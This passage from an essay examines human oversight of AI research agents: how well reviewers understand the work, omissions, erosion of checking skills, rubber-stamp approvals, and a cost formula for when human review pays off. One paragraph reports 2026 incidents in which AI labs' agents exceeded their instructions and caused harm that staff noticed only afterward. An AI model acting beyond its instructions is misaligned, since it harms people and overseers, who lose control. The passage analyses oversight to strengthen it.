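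Asking people whether they understand something is a poor way to test whether they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations of another AI's decisions raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and also increased their trust, but these ratings can't show whether they understood any better. A scientist can test her understanding of an agent's analysis by predicting what will happen if the agent changes one part of it, then having the agent make the change.

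Omissions are especially hard to notice, as with the data column that Kosmos overlooked. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-written review that seemed competent until the researchers discovered that it had left out eleven of the papers they had assigned. They could notice this because they had chosen the papers.

A result can also be correct without anyone understanding it, as some formally checked proofs are. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) regards such a result as potential progress until people can explain, criticize and build on it. The paper allows scientists to postpone understanding when a faster answer would save many lives. Postponing it is reasonable for a single result, but people who do so for a whole research program will eventually be unable to judge where the program should go next.

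### Losing the skill to check

Lotz and Wenzel argue that only people who can check a result can take responsibility for it, and that someone who has never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent has done it properly. A laboratory could therefore keep its human checks and still lose their benefit. In the example above, the scientist recognized all six wrong analyses that the program flagged. If she fell out of practice and recognized only three, five wrong analyses would get through each week, almost as many as when she sampled at random without the program.

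There is little evidence that long reliance on AI erodes scientists' skills. He and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance weakened programmers' understanding of their code, but their source for the long-term claim is a conceptual framework, not a measurement. The experiments on understanding were too short to settle the question. A better test would follow young researchers for several years and occasionally ask them to find errors in an analysis without using AI.

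The loss may also affect the next generation of scientists more than the present one. Senior scientists learned to recognize bad analyses partly by producing bad ones themselves. If agents take over the analyses that beginners used to do, laboratories will still need to give beginners some of that work to train them, even though it is slower. Competition gives each laboratory a reason to leave this training to others.

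### Approval without influence

A person can approve an agent's work without having any effect on it. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that an institution can accept a complete-looking text as a research achievement even if nobody is mistaken about how a model produced it. The software company's silent approvals may have been like this, but some reviewers probably read the code and found nothing to add, and an approval rate can't distinguish between these cases.

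A person has real influence over research if they can change the goal, the method or the decision to continue, and sometimes do. The scientists in the DiscoveryAgent projects clearly had influence over goals. An economist studying home insurance in Florida repeatedly had to steer the agents away from claims about causes and back to describing the data. A computational biologist had to rewrite many of the proposed hypotheses so that they addressed a meaningful question, and compared the job to supervising an early-stage graduate student.

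It is less certain whether this steering improved the research. On the protein task, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.551 in a run with a scientist guiding it and 0.531 in a run without one. The two runs also used different models for part of the work and had different budgets, so Queen and colleagues do not credit the improvement to the scientist alone.

Influence over methods was weaker, as the mistaken gene families show. Influence over stopping depends on when the scientist can step in. In two of the projects, the agents could make up to 25 requests in a round before she made her next choice. This is acceptable for data analysis, because she can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but she can't undo an email, a payment or an attack on someone else's computer. In several incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents exceeded their instructions, and staff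 recognized some of these incidents only after the harm had occurred. Agents should need a person's permission before taking any action that can't be undone, because a pause between rounds comes too late.

### When a human step is worth the delay

Suppose p is the chance that a piece of work still contains a harmful error after the automatic checks, and c is the chance that a person would notice the error and prevent the harm. H is the cost of that harm, and D is the cost of waiting for the person. If we count only the errors she might prevent, the step is worth the delay when

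p × c × H > D

If 2 percent of the work contains such an error and the reviewer would stop half of these errors, review is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is more than 100 times as bad as the delay from a review. If she approves nearly everything unread and would stop only one error in 20, the harm has to be more than 1,000 times as bad.

Requiring a scientist to sign off on a routine analysis mostly adds delay when a reliable test has already checked the analysis and the laboratory can easily repeat it. The scientist's time is better spent checking whether the test measures the right thing. A human decision matters much more before a laboratory orders a dangerous experiment, gives agents access to outside systems or uses a new model to build its successor, because the harm could be large and hard to reverse.

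But a high H does not help if c is close to zero, as it is when the reviewer sees only a polished report, has no time to investigate, shares the agent's misconception or has no authority to refuse. Adding a second reviewer with the same report and deadline would change little. Giving the first reviewer the record, an auditor built on a different model and the right to stop the work would help more.

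Laboratories can measure c instead of assuming it. Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper to test their audit agents, and a laboratory could test its human reviewers by planting errors in its ordinary work, then removing them before anyone relies on the results. If reviewers catch few of the errors, the laboratory should give them less to review or better tools. If that doesn't help, human review is only slowing the research down, and the laboratory should not count it as a safeguard.
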